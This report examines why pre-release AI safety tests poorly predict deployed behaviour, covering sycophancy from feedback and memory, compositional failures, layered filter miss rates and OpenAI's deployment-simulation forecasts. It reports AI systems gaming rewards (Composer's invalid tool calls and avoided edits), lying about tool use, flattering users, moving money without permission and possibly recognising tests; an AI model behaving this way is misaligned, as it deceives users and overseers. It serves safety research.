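Users know things that no test contains, such as whether the customer's $90 arrived or a programmer's code ran. Users' complaints exposed GPT-4o's flattery within days, after the ratings and tests had failed to. OpenAI still considers a thumbs-down useful because it usually means something went wrong.

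Feedback can also help predict how people will react to a new version. Han and colleagues ran their heart predictor on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts for ten earlier versions of the chatbot. Its scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in hearts that those versions later received from real users. The predictor forecasts hearts well, but a company that used it alone to approve releases would be selecting mainly for a positive tone.

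The strongest case comes from programming, where a user's later actions reveal more than a click does. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, retrains its Composer model on real use and can release a new version as often as every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that simulating a computer is much easier than simulating the person who directs it, so training on real use avoids the errors that come from simulating users. In an A/B test, the retrained model's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

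Composer also learned to exploit gaps in the reward. At first, Cursor discarded every example in which the model made an invalid tool call, so the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a bad score. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. The share of replies with edits began to fall sharply. Staff noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

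Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real people are trying to get work done. This is plausible for code, because a programmer soon notices that nothing has changed. It is less convincing for compliments or marriage advice, because the user may never find out that the answer was bad. The simulated customers with failed bookings gave their ratings long before they would have discovered the problem at the airport.

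### Memory and flattery

In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI wrote that stored memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that the company had no evidence of a broad effect. Later studies found that memory broadly increased sycophancy in many models.

For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 messages each. They then asked five models for personal advice, with and without a profile drawn from a student's conversations, and checked how often each model failed to point out that the person asking was at fault. Profiles increased this kind of agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. The profiles made no significant difference to GPT-5.1 or Llama 4 Scout, although Llama became more agreeable when given the full conversations.

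Users are often right, so agreeing with them isn't always a fault. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) therefore counted only agreement with claims that a good answer would have challenged. They wrote 3,298 messages for invented people and sent them to 14 models, with or without a one-paragraph profile of the person.

| What came before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement (percentage points) |
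|---|---|
| The person's own profile | +6.97 |
| The profile, then a long conversation about science and coding | +2.42 |
| The long conversation alone | −1.45 |

Putting a user's own profile in the context made all 14 models more sycophantic, by between 0.3 points (Claude Opus 4.6) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). Someone else's profile had little effect, so the cause was the match between the profile and the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving profiles out of the context when a task requires factual correction. Their profiles were detailed and appeared right next to the question, so a real product's incomplete memory may have a smaller effect.

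Those experiments used ready-made memories. An agent that writes its own notes can also turn a user's opinion into a lasting instruction. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who insists that throwing things away is never right and praises a method of keeping everything. The agent saves this as a preference. In a new conversation, the user asks for a decluttering guide for a client, and the agent writes one that advises the client to catalogue every item.

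The study ran 1,600 such tasks on 16 models with two agent programs. When the agent had saved the user's claim, its answers in the next conversation relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs. When it had saved nothing, the figure was still 35.6%, because a model can reach the same view by itself. In 38.8% of runs, the note stated the claim with more authority than the user had, for instance by presenting an opinion as a fact.

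The gap between 68.1% and 35.6% may exaggerate the effect of saving, because the agents chose what to save and may have picked claims they were already inclined to accept. The tests of remedies are better evidence because the researchers intervened. Editing the stored note cut failures from 36.3% to 30.3% with one agent program and from 37.9% to 31.6% with the other, and worked better than correcting the agent in conversation. Both reductions come from MiniMax-M3, which saved the claim in only about 23% of runs in the main experiment, so a drop of about six points is fairly large.

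Newer models failed much less often. GPT-5.5 failed in 70.8% of runs with the agent program Hermes, and GPT-6 Sol failed in 15.2%. But Mao and colleagues found that a saved note still more than doubled the failure rate of the later generations.

It is less clear how much this changes the people who use such products. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), 992 people talked with a chatbot about their relationships on five consecutive days. They were randomly assigned a chatbot that remembered earlier sessions, one that had their answers to a long survey, or one with no personal information. Whichever version they had, people felt closer to the chatbot and found it more useful as the days passed. Memory didn't make them feel closer to it or accept more of its impossible suggestions.

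The study did find one sign of a feedback loop. The amount of personal information in people's messages grew faster when the chatbot had memory, which would give it more to remember. This result needs repeating because it came from an exploratory analysis that covered only five days and didn't correct for multiple tests.

### Outputs that return as input

A system can also affect its own later input by changing something outside itself. Pan, Jones and colleagues showed in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024) that this can make behaviour worse even though the weights stay fixed. In one experiment, a model wrote posts for a simulated Twitter audience, read its earlier posts and revised them to get more engagement. Over the rounds, the posts became more engaging and also more toxic. In another experiment, an agent tried to pay an invoice, received an error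 about insufficient funds, and moved money from a different account without permission. The error message pushed the agent towards a harmful solution without anyone rating its behaviour, and a test that ended after the agent's first action would have missed this.

Grok's "MechaHitler" surname came from the same kind of loop.

Users can also carry the effects of a system's output back to it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, using software that allowed the researchers to study patterns without reading individual chats. In one pattern, users asked for the exact wording of romantic messages, sent it with few or no changes, and returned at once for the next instruction, over 50 to 100 or more exchanges. Each message that Claude wrote affected the relationship, and the other person's response then shaped the next request. In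 about 50 cases, users had sent messages that Claude drafted or coached, and many of them, including one who wrote "it wasn't me", regretted it immediately.

Williams and colleagues simulated a version of this loop with advice about risky choices. If the model persuaded a user to try something harmful, such as smoking, and the user enjoyed it, the ratings for the rest of the conversation went up. Training on those ratings made the model leave out the drawbacks. The researchers call this setting unrealistic because it assumed that every user would have a good experience, but it shows how a model's advice can raise the ratings that are then used to reinforce that advice.

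### Whose reactions count

Very few people react to messages. Users of Meta's chatbot gave hearts to about 0.1% of its messages, so the 28% increase amounted to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. Hearts were most common in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing. A model trained on them learns mostly from people who use it for those purposes, and then answers a tax question in the same style.

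The instructions people receive also affect what they reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three public datasets in which people chose between AI answers. In one, where paid workers chose the more helpful answer, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%. In another, which sampled people in five countries to study differences in values, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, favoured the more validating answer by 23.4 percentage points when a user made a false claim about morals or relationships. The five-country group slightly favoured the less validating answer in such cases. The preference for flattery therefore varies between groups, and a developer can reduce its influence by changing who rates the answers and what they are asked to judge.

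Other evidence suggests that users' approval is a poor guide to whether an AI helps them in personal matters. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. Those who did were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say they had chosen their AI because it gave the most useful advice.

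*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that models endorsed users' actions 47% more often than humans did in response to open-ended requests for advice. In experiments with 1,604 people, flattering answers about personal conflicts made participants less willing to repair them, which also affects the other person in the conflict, who cannot rate the answer.

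Real ratings show a similar tension. Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, such as those in which Claude confirmed that someone was being persecuted. Severe cases were rare, and the most common type appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a thumbs-up more often than average. Most users who had acted on a false belief still held it when the conversation ended, so they could hardly have flagged the problem in their ratings. People who rate conversations may differ from those who don't, and the study can't show how the majority who gave no rating felt.

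Some users value the validation, and they may be right to. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) collected users' accounts of ChatGPT's flattery. One person wrote, "I can't tell what's real anymore", while others described the support as healing after depression or trauma. A single rating can't show whether the comfort helps someone recover or keeps them away from other people.

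Companies have proposed measuring long-term satisfaction instead, but return visits are an imperfect measure of it. Han and colleagues found that new users had 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week if the share of first-day replies they gave hearts to was 10 percentage points higher. Continued use may or may not be good for the user. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and MIT, in which those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have caused these outcomes, or unhappy people may have used ChatGPT more.

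Asking users later, once they can judge the answer, would give a better signal. The shop could ask a week afterwards whether the refund arrived and whether the assistant's explanation of the policy was right. Fewer customers would respond, but a cheerful false promise would no longer get a good rating.

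## Why can parts that pass their own tests fail together?

A shop could test its retriever, filters, router and model separately, and all of them could pass. The finished assistant might still fail, for five reasons:

1. Each part changes the input that the next part receives.
2. The settings combine in more ways than anyone can test.
3. The configuration changes after the tests.
4. Users adapt to the product.
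5. Rare failures need more trials than a test provides.

The effect of parts on each other limits only tests of single parts, but the other four reasons also limit tests of the complete product. Some of these limits come from cost, but others would remain whatever the budget.

### Failures without a faulty part

Engineers saw this kind of failure long before language models. *Engineering a Safer World*, by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, describes the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander. The spacecraft's legs produced false signals when they unfolded during the descent, as engineers expected. The software's designers understood such signals to mean that the craft had landed, so the software shut down the engines too early. The legs and the software both met their requirements, so testing each against its own requirements would have found nothing wrong.

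Similarly, a moderation filter that passes its tests on requests alone can fail when documents are attached. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) gave five filter models 6,795 harmful requests, first alone and then with five harmless Wikipedia documents. The documents changed 10.9% of the verdicts on average, and 72% of those changes were from right to wrong. Adding a single document produced most of the effect.

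When the same models judged a request and its answer together, adding documents changed 8.4% of verdicts. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable of the five filters on requests, but the most stable of the three Llama Guard models on answers. A company could avoid the problem by showing the filter only the user's own words, but the filter then couldn't detect instructions hidden in a document.

*LongGuard* (2026) compared 15 moderation filters and found that two, WildGuard and ShieldGemma, performed far worse on long inputs, while GPT-OSS-SafeGuard and PolyGuard still performed well.

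Two changes that each help can also do worse together than one of them alone. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) measured recall, the share of relevant cases that a model catches, on a security task. With neutral prompts, Gemini 3 Flash scored 52.8%. Security-minded wording raised this to 67.4% in the user's prompt and to 98.5% in the system prompt. With both, recall was 85.7%. Someone who tested each change separately would have kept both and ended up with recall almost 13 points lower than with the system prompt change alone.

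Better information doesn't always make an agent safer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, added software that predicts the consequences of an agent's next action. When Qwen3.5-27B received the predictions as advice, its safety score on digital office tasks fell from 76.8 to 73.4 out of 100. When the software could block actions, the score rose to 85.1. Blocking also raised GLM-5.3-Flash's safety score from 64.4 to 74.5, but reduced its task completion from 85.7 to 77.3. Some safety gains remained even when the researchers corrupted the predictions, so accurate predictions can't explain all of the gains. A more accurate predictor might therefore not make the agent any safer.

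*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives a short proof that two safe agents can form an unsafe pair. Suppose one agent can read customer records and another can email outsiders. Neither can leak the records alone, but together they can. In general, if a forbidden result *f* requires two capabilities, *u*₁ and *u*₂, an agent with only one of them can't reach *f*, but a pair that has both may.

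The paper applies this mathematics, which Spera acknowledges is not new, to AI agents. If developers list which abilities combine to produce which others, an algorithm can quickly work out everything a group of agents could do. Spera's company has a provisional patent on the checking method. Such combinations are common. Of 900 recorded tasks with several tools, 42.6% included a step that needed more than one ability at once, though most such steps are presumably harmless.

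Testing each part separately therefore can't, even in principle, guarantee that the whole system is safe. Developers can find many bad interactions by testing the parts together, but it is hard to know which combinations to try.

### A million configurations

Suppose the shop's assistant has 20 settings that can each be on or off, such as memory, web search and the reranker. These settings allow 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 configurations. At one minute each, testing them all would take about two years, and every further setting would double the time.

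Software engineers can avoid most of this work with combinatorial testing, which covers every combination of a few settings instead of every complete configuration. Twenty two-valued settings form 190 pairs, and each pair has four possible states, which makes 760 cases. One test covers 190 of these. Eight well-chosen tests cover all 760, according to a formula in the survey *Combinatorial Aspects of Covering Arrays*.

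Larger groups need more tests, but still surprisingly few. *Combinatorial Methods for Testing and Analysis of Critical Software and Security Systems* (Kuhn, Simos and Kacker, 2019) gives the example of 34 switches, which have about 17 billion configurations. Only 33 tests cover every combination of settings for any three switches, and 85 cover every combination for any four.

The method works if failures depend on only a few factors. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US standards institute NIST, reports that all or nearly all the software failures it studied involved one to six factors. In recalled medical devices, a single factor caused 65% of software faults, and one or two factors caused 96%.

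Kuhn and colleagues also checked the method against 36,626 tests of how web browsers handle events. A selection of 1,818 tests that covered every combination of four factors found all 72 failures. A selection of 1,342 tests that covered combinations of only three factors found 27.

This evidence comes from ordinary software, and how well the pattern holds for language models is an open question. A system prompt has endless possible wordings, so testers have to choose a few to represent the rest. A model's answers also vary, so one run per configuration isn't enough. If a combination fails once in 1,000 requests, testers need about 3,000 requests to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure. Testing the eight configurations that cover every pair would therefore take about 24,000 requests, which many companies could afford.

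The number of configurations is therefore mainly a problem of how much testing to do, and testers need to do less than the figure of a million suggests. But they can't vary a condition they haven't thought of. One such condition, an idle session, was enough to trigger the bug that deleted Claude Code's reasoning.

### Changes after the test

A test result applies to the configuration the testers used, and they may not know exactly what that was. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), Claude Opus 5 was supposed to judge 1,119 actions proposed by AI agents, in 112 batches, but an older model, Opus 4.8, completed 50 of the batches. Twelve of the switches to Opus 4.8 followed a refusal, but for 36, the only trace was a log field that named the model.

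The switches affected some collections more than others. Opus 4.8 judged 79% of the dangerous actions in one collection and 32% in another, so any difference in results between the two collections could have come partly from the change of model.

Replacing a filter's model can also change the mistakes it makes. As a judge, Claude Sonnet 5 let through 95 of 560 dangerous actions, while Sonnet 4.6 let through 21. But Sonnet 5 raised false alarms on only 4 of 379 harmless actions, compared with 76 for Sonnet 4.6. Yang delivered the tasks differently to the two models, which may account for some of the difference. An earlier set of results, recorded as coming from the same Sonnet 4.6, had only 6 false alarms.

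Much of this problem is a matter of cost, because companies can keep each model at a fixed version, log which model produced each reply and repeat their tests after every change. But they can't control what will be on the web pages that a search tool reads next month, or in the memories that users have yet to create, so their tests can include only examples of such material.

### Users who adapt

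Before release, testers have to guess what people will ask, or reuse requests from an earlier product. After release, an attacker can see which requests a filter blocks and keep rewording a request until it gets through. A filter that misses 1% of harmful requests offers little protection against someone who has found a request in that 1% and can send it again. Yang's results come from fixed collections of actions, and Yang warns against using the results to estimate how well the filters would withstand such an attacker.

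People with no bad intentions also adapt. *Engineering a Safer World* discusses the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized near Zeebrugge in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open. The port's ramp couldn't reach the upper car deck at high tide, so the crew lowered the bow by filling the forward ballast tanks. To keep to the schedule, the officer responsible for checking the doors often left them before the ship cast off. Each habit solved a practical problem, but together they left the ferry with a low bow and no one checking the doors.

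Similarly, if the shop's staff approve large refunds that the assistant recommends, they might read the first hundred carefully and then, after months of good recommendations, approve them almost automatically. A test in the first week would then overstate how carefully staff check refunds a year later.

Developers can anticipate some of this by hiring skilled attackers and running longer trials, if they can accept the delay. But no amount of testing lets them observe people's reactions to a product before those people have used it.

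### Ten thousand tests without a failure

Suppose the shop runs 10,000 independent tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% for *p* = 0.0003. The tests rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, 100 million requests would produce 30,000 failures, but the test results are also consistent with zero.

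The general rule is that *n* tests without a failure leave room for a rate of up to about 3/*n*.

| Tests without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures in 100 million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 300 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 |

A million tests would cost $10,000 at one cent each, or $5 million if each were a long agent task costing $5. A person or a program also has to grade the answers. An automated grader that is wrong once in 1,000 times would make about 1,000 mistakes in a million tests, which could easily hide a handful of real failures.

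A developer with enough resources could run the tests required for any row of the table, but no number of tests can prove that the failure rate is zero. The calculation also assumes that the tests are a random sample of real requests. If they leave out a situation that users will encounter, even 300 million successes put no limit on the failure rate in that situation.

### Why the miss rates of filters do not multiply

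Companies often use several filters in the hope that one will catch what another misses. Suppose two filters each miss 10% of harmful requests. Of 1,000 such requests, the first misses 100. If the filters' mistakes are independent, the second misses 10 of those 100, so 1% of harmful requests get past both. But requests that one filter misses may also be hard for the other to catch. If the second misses 60 of the 100, 6% get past both.

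Yang measured this overlap by testing five checks on the same 560 actions, all of which a safe system should block. One check was a set of 174 fixed rules that search an action's text for dangerous patterns, and the other four were language models acting as judges. The table gives the results for two pairs of checks.

| Pair | Missed separately | Missed by both if independent | Missed by both in the test |
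|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and Opus judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Of the 59 dangerous actions the Opus judge missed, the Haiku judge missed 29 and the rules missed only 7. The rules were less accurate than Haiku on their own but much better at catching Opus's mistakes.

To compare such combinations, Yang calculates how many independent filters would let through the same share:

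*n* = ln *P* / ln *g*

Here *P* is the share of dangerous actions that all the filters miss, and *g* is the geometric mean of their separate miss rates. In the invented example with a joint miss rate of 6%, *n* = ln 0.06 / ln 0.1 = 1.22, so the two filters are equivalent to little more than one. In Yang's test, the two judges were equivalent to 1.32 independent filters, and the rules combined with the Opus judge were equivalent to 2.06.

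Using judges from different companies helped little. When Yang counted only blocked actions as caught, a pair from OpenAI and DeepSeek was equivalent to 1.26 filters, and the four main judges together were equivalent to 1.65. Adding the rules raised this to 2.77.

The results depend on how testers count a judge's requests for human review. The OpenAI judge asked for review of 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. Those actions are stopped if a person is there to respond, but otherwise they may go ahead. Five of Yang's conclusions changed with the counting method, each time in favour of the judge that asked for review most often.

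Improving a filter may also add nothing to the system. Yang added a cloud computing pack to the rules, which cut their miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. But any group of three judges already caught every additional action that the rules now blocked. A company that tested the rules separately would have measured an improvement that had no effect on what got through the whole system.

The rules did worse on unfamiliar material, missing 52.9% of dangerous actions in a collection about cloud services and similar systems. A filter that misses half of dangerous actions can reduce another filter's misses only by about half, even if their mistakes are independent. The rules and judges also failed together more often on risky code collected by another team than in Yang's main test.

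It is unclear why the judges make the same mistakes. Some actions may be hard for any language model to judge. Yang estimated that this explains between 32% and 62% of the overlap, depending on the method.

Companies can measure how often their filters miss the same examples by running them all on one set, which takes little more work than testing them separately. They need many examples, though, because joint misses are rare. In one of Yang's three collections, none of the 129 dangerous actions got past both the rules and a judge, but the true rate could still be as high as 2.3%.

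### Safety as a property of the whole system

Leveson concludes from accidents such as the Mars landing that "safety is a system property, not a component property" (quoted in *System safety engineering*, 2014). A component can be reliable, meaning that it meets its specification, and still contribute to an accident. A system with an unreliable component can also be safe if it is designed to stop safely when that component fails.

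Safety engineers usually assess a product for the setting where people will use it. For a self-driving car, they consider the road layout, speed limits and weather. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call this "downstream" safety. Safety work on leading AI models is mostly "upstream". It examines what a model might do, such as explain how to make a bomb, without considering a particular use. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that claims about a component's safety mean very little unless they refer to a particular use.

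Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor applied this view to language models in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI Snake Oil in 2024. One of their examples is an email asking someone to open an attachment before an urgent deadline. The email is harmless if the attachment is a project plan and fraudulent if it contains malicious software. A model that writes only the email has no access to the attachment, so it could prevent this fraud only by refusing to write ordinary emails too. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse outside the model, for example in the software that scans incoming mail.

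Their argument is mainly about misuse, and they consider it weaker for accidents and other failures. They accept that some outputs, such as sexual images of children, are harmful in any context, and they see some value in testing and training models for safety. In a reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, Cullen O'Keefe argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and that blanket rules for either side are unhelpful.

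Testing models separately is still useful because someone can remove or replace the parts around them. Claude Mythos, for example, is Claude Fable with fewer filters, and anyone who downloads an open model can run it without any. A fault in a widely used model can also affect thousands of products, and correcting it once takes less work than adding a defence to each product.

Tests of a complete system can hide a fault in one of its parts. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a stress test in which Llama 3.1 attempted violations in 82% of cases, but violations took effect in only 41% of cases because outside checks blocked the rest. A test that counted only actual harm would have missed half the attempts. If a developer later removed those checks to make the agent faster, the harm could double without any change to the model.

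### Testing the whole application

The obvious response is to test the assembled product. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) describes how Singapore's government technology agency did this with two public chatbots. The agency sent each test message to the complete application and judged the reply without looking at the prompts, documents or filters inside.

The agency first listed the risks that mattered for a public service, including offensive content, unqualified medical, legal or financial advice, and political statements. The medical tests would not apply to a chatbot for teaching biology, because it should answer such questions. The team then wrote 1,600 basic prompts and turned them into 33,600 harder ones using attack templates. A language model checked whether the chatbots refused, and each chatbot's score was the share of its replies that were safe. The two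 chatbots gave notably different replies, and the developers could correct the problems before release.

This kind of test includes the parts' effects on each other, so it answers the most direct objection to testing them separately. But it covers only the configuration in use that day, and Goh and colleagues warn that a perfect score doesn't mean zero risk. If all 35,200 safe replies were independent tests, the rule of 3/*n* would put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 0.009%. However, each of the 1,600 basic prompts had an average of 21 variants, which probably succeed or fail together. If only the basic prompts count as independent tests, the limit is about 0.19%, or 190,000 failures in 100 million similar requests.

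The tests covered simple or common attacks that a reasonably knowledgeable user might try. Goh and colleagues left multi-turn conversations, multilingual prompts, and images for later work. They also didn't measure usefulness, so a chatbot that refused everything would have scored perfectly. They intend their method to complement developers' tests of models, not replace them.

Later guidance from Singapore AISI covers more of the system. It advises evaluators to access the product as its users do, reproduce its memory, tools, filters and connections to other services, and isolate the test from live systems. These aims partly conflict. The shop can't let a test issue hundreds of real refunds, so it has to build a substitute for the payment service, and the test can't check any differences between the substitute and the real service. A model may also recognise an artificial setting and behave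 differently in it.

To find out why a complete system failed, evaluators still have to examine its parts. If a customer's address leaks, for example, the fault may be in the tool that fetched it or in the filter that should have removed it. Singapore AISI recommends component tests and logs. It also considers monitoring after release essential because connections, users' habits and outside conditions change.

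Testing everything together also doesn't help if nobody measures the relevant behaviour. OpenAI tried its flattering GPT-4o update on real users inside ChatGPT, but its release process had no test for flattery. Each test also fits one product so closely that its results are hard to transfer to others. A good score for the shop's assistant is weak evidence about a bank's assistant, even if both run on the same model.

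## How well can tests before release predict behaviour after it?

Testers who write their own requests can miss what real users will ask. Deployment simulation avoids this by replaying users' past conversations and letting a new model write the next reply. In June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI published a detailed trial of the method, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They forecast how often new models would misbehave and compared the forecasts with what happened after release.

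### Replaying old conversations

Suppose developers want to know how GPT-5.4 will behave while people are still using GPT-5.2. The method has five steps:

1. The developers pick random user messages from recent GPT-5.2 conversations. They keep everything up to each chosen message and delete the rest.
2. GPT-5.4 writes the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the live product.
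3. An automated audit searches the new replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.
4. For each known or newly found kind, a grader (a language model with fixed instructions) flags the replies that contain it. The share of flagged replies is the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader checks real GPT-5.4 conversations, and the developers compare the two rates.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations came from the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, with more than half from GPT-5.4. GPT-5 was the starting point, which left three releases to forecast.

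They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were types of harmful content, such as hate or help with violence. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. One of these was "calculator hacking", in which the model uses the web browser tool as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search.

The sample excluded business accounts, "Temporary Chats", conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. Some people presumably use Temporary Chats for their most sensitive questions, so the forecasts may not hold for those chats.

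Grading errors can also make a forecast look more accurate than it is. If the grader always misses a certain kind of lie, the forecast and the later measurement can agree even though both are too low.

### Predicting the direction of a change

The simplest forecast is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared deployment simulation with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of real requests that earlier models had handled badly. They applied both methods to nine kinds of harmful content over three releases, which gave 27 changes to predict.

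| Change in the real rate | Right with deployment simulation | Right with difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5-fold | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| Smaller | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |

Deployment simulation predicted large changes clearly better than difficult prompts did, but neither method did much better than chance on small ones. The difficult prompts missed six large changes, three of which concerned extremism. None of the models gave an unsafe answer to any of the extremism prompts, so the test scores stayed the same while the real rate of such answers rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

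Deployment simulation's one miss was sexual content from GPT-5.2, which was forecast to become rarer but became more common. The exact percentages are uncertain because there are only thirteen cases and the same categories recur in them. For large changes across all 20 behaviours, including the dishonest ones, the forecast direction of change was right 84% of the time.

### Predicting the rate

A developer deciding whether to release a model also needs to know how common a problem will be. Across 60 forecasts (20 behaviours for each of three releases), forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts the same. OpenAI's own summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a median error of 1.5-fold. With an error of that size, the forecast for a behaviour that occurs 10 times per 100,000 replies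 would be either 15 or about 6.7.

The correlation is less impressive than it sounds because some behaviours are more than 100 times as common as others, and common ones tend to stay common from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

Williams and colleagues' main preregistered hypothesis was that the forecasts would be more accurate than assuming nothing would change. The results did not support it. The forecasts were better for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but their average score was no better (*p* = 0.66). The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies.

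| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools about three times as often as GPT-5.2. But the forecast for fabricated facts was poor enough to cancel out this success in the overall score. Calculator hacking was forecast to fall sharply, but the real rate tripled, so the forecast was about 21 times too low. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method.

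The forecasts did better where behaviour changed a lot. They beat the old rates for 8 of the 11 behaviours that changed at least 1.5-fold and for 3 of the 9 that changed less. This is encouraging because large changes matter most for safety. But before release, a developer can't know which behaviours will change a lot, and a forecast of a big change may be a mistake.

The timing also weakens the test a little. The team registered its first forecasts on March 6, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release, it improved the replay software and registered new forecasts on April 20. These were still blind, because nobody on the team looked at the real results until the next day. The original forecasts had not beaten the old rates either.

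Williams and colleagues then found two mistakes in their data, both of which favoured their method. After correcting them, they found that deployment simulation estimated rates better than the difficult prompts did in 6 of 9 categories, down from 8. They reported every version of the results, including those that looked better.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because people ask the new model different things than they asked the old one, or because the test environment differs from the live product. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 after its release. Any gap between the rates in this replay and the real rates must come from the test environment or from chance. The difference between this replay and a replay of GPT-5.2's conversations measures the effect of using old conversations.

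The two errors multiply. If the test environment halves the measured rate and the old conversations multiply it by 1.5, the forecast is 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 of the real rate. The total error is then smaller than the environment error alone.

Differences between the test environment and deployment caused the largest errors. If the two had matched perfectly, the worst forecast would have been wrong by about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main fault was running the replays through different software from what serves ChatGPT, which they have since corrected. The test used the same weights as deployment, but slight differences in the environment still made the forecast badly wrong.

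Later releases show some progress. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) called the method experimental and warned of "sometimes significant biases". The *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (June 2026) reports a median environment error of 1.2-fold for harmful content and 1.5-fold for dishonest and similar behaviour.

OpenAI also changed its comparison for GPT-5.6 Sol. It replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with both models and compared the two replays, instead of comparing one replay with real traffic. If the test environment halves both models' rates of a behaviour, the ratio between them is still right. From this comparison, OpenAI forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and that poor responses on mental health would fall by about 40%.

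However, OpenAI had changed the replay software so much that it couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5. The release after GPT-5.4 therefore lacked the fifth step, which lets people find out whether the method works.

### Rates that change within one release

The weekly rate of a typical behaviour varied more within one release than between one release and the next, so a developer who attributed every rise or fall to a new model would often be wrong. The behaviours with the largest changes varied more between releases.

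It is hard to tell what caused the weekly changes. OpenAI updated system prompts and made other adjustments during these periods, so the same weights ran in different configurations. Users' habits also change, for example when a school term begins.

Chance probably contributes too. If the 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations were spread evenly over about seven weeks, each week had around 27,000. A behaviour that occurs 5 times per 100,000 replies would appear once or twice a week, and the measured rate would be three times as high in a week with three cases as in a week with one.

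Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from long periods to cover more situations, but concluded that the most recent ones might give better forecasts. No sample of conversations can account for changes the company makes to the system prompt after release.

### Whether a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it expects to be graded would pass a safety test and then misbehave in use. Replayed conversations come from real people, so they should contain few signs of a test.

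Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2 in three ways. A separate copy of the model classified each conversation as real use or a test. Monitors searched the original model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test and, separately, for any thoughts about how someone might grade or oversee it.

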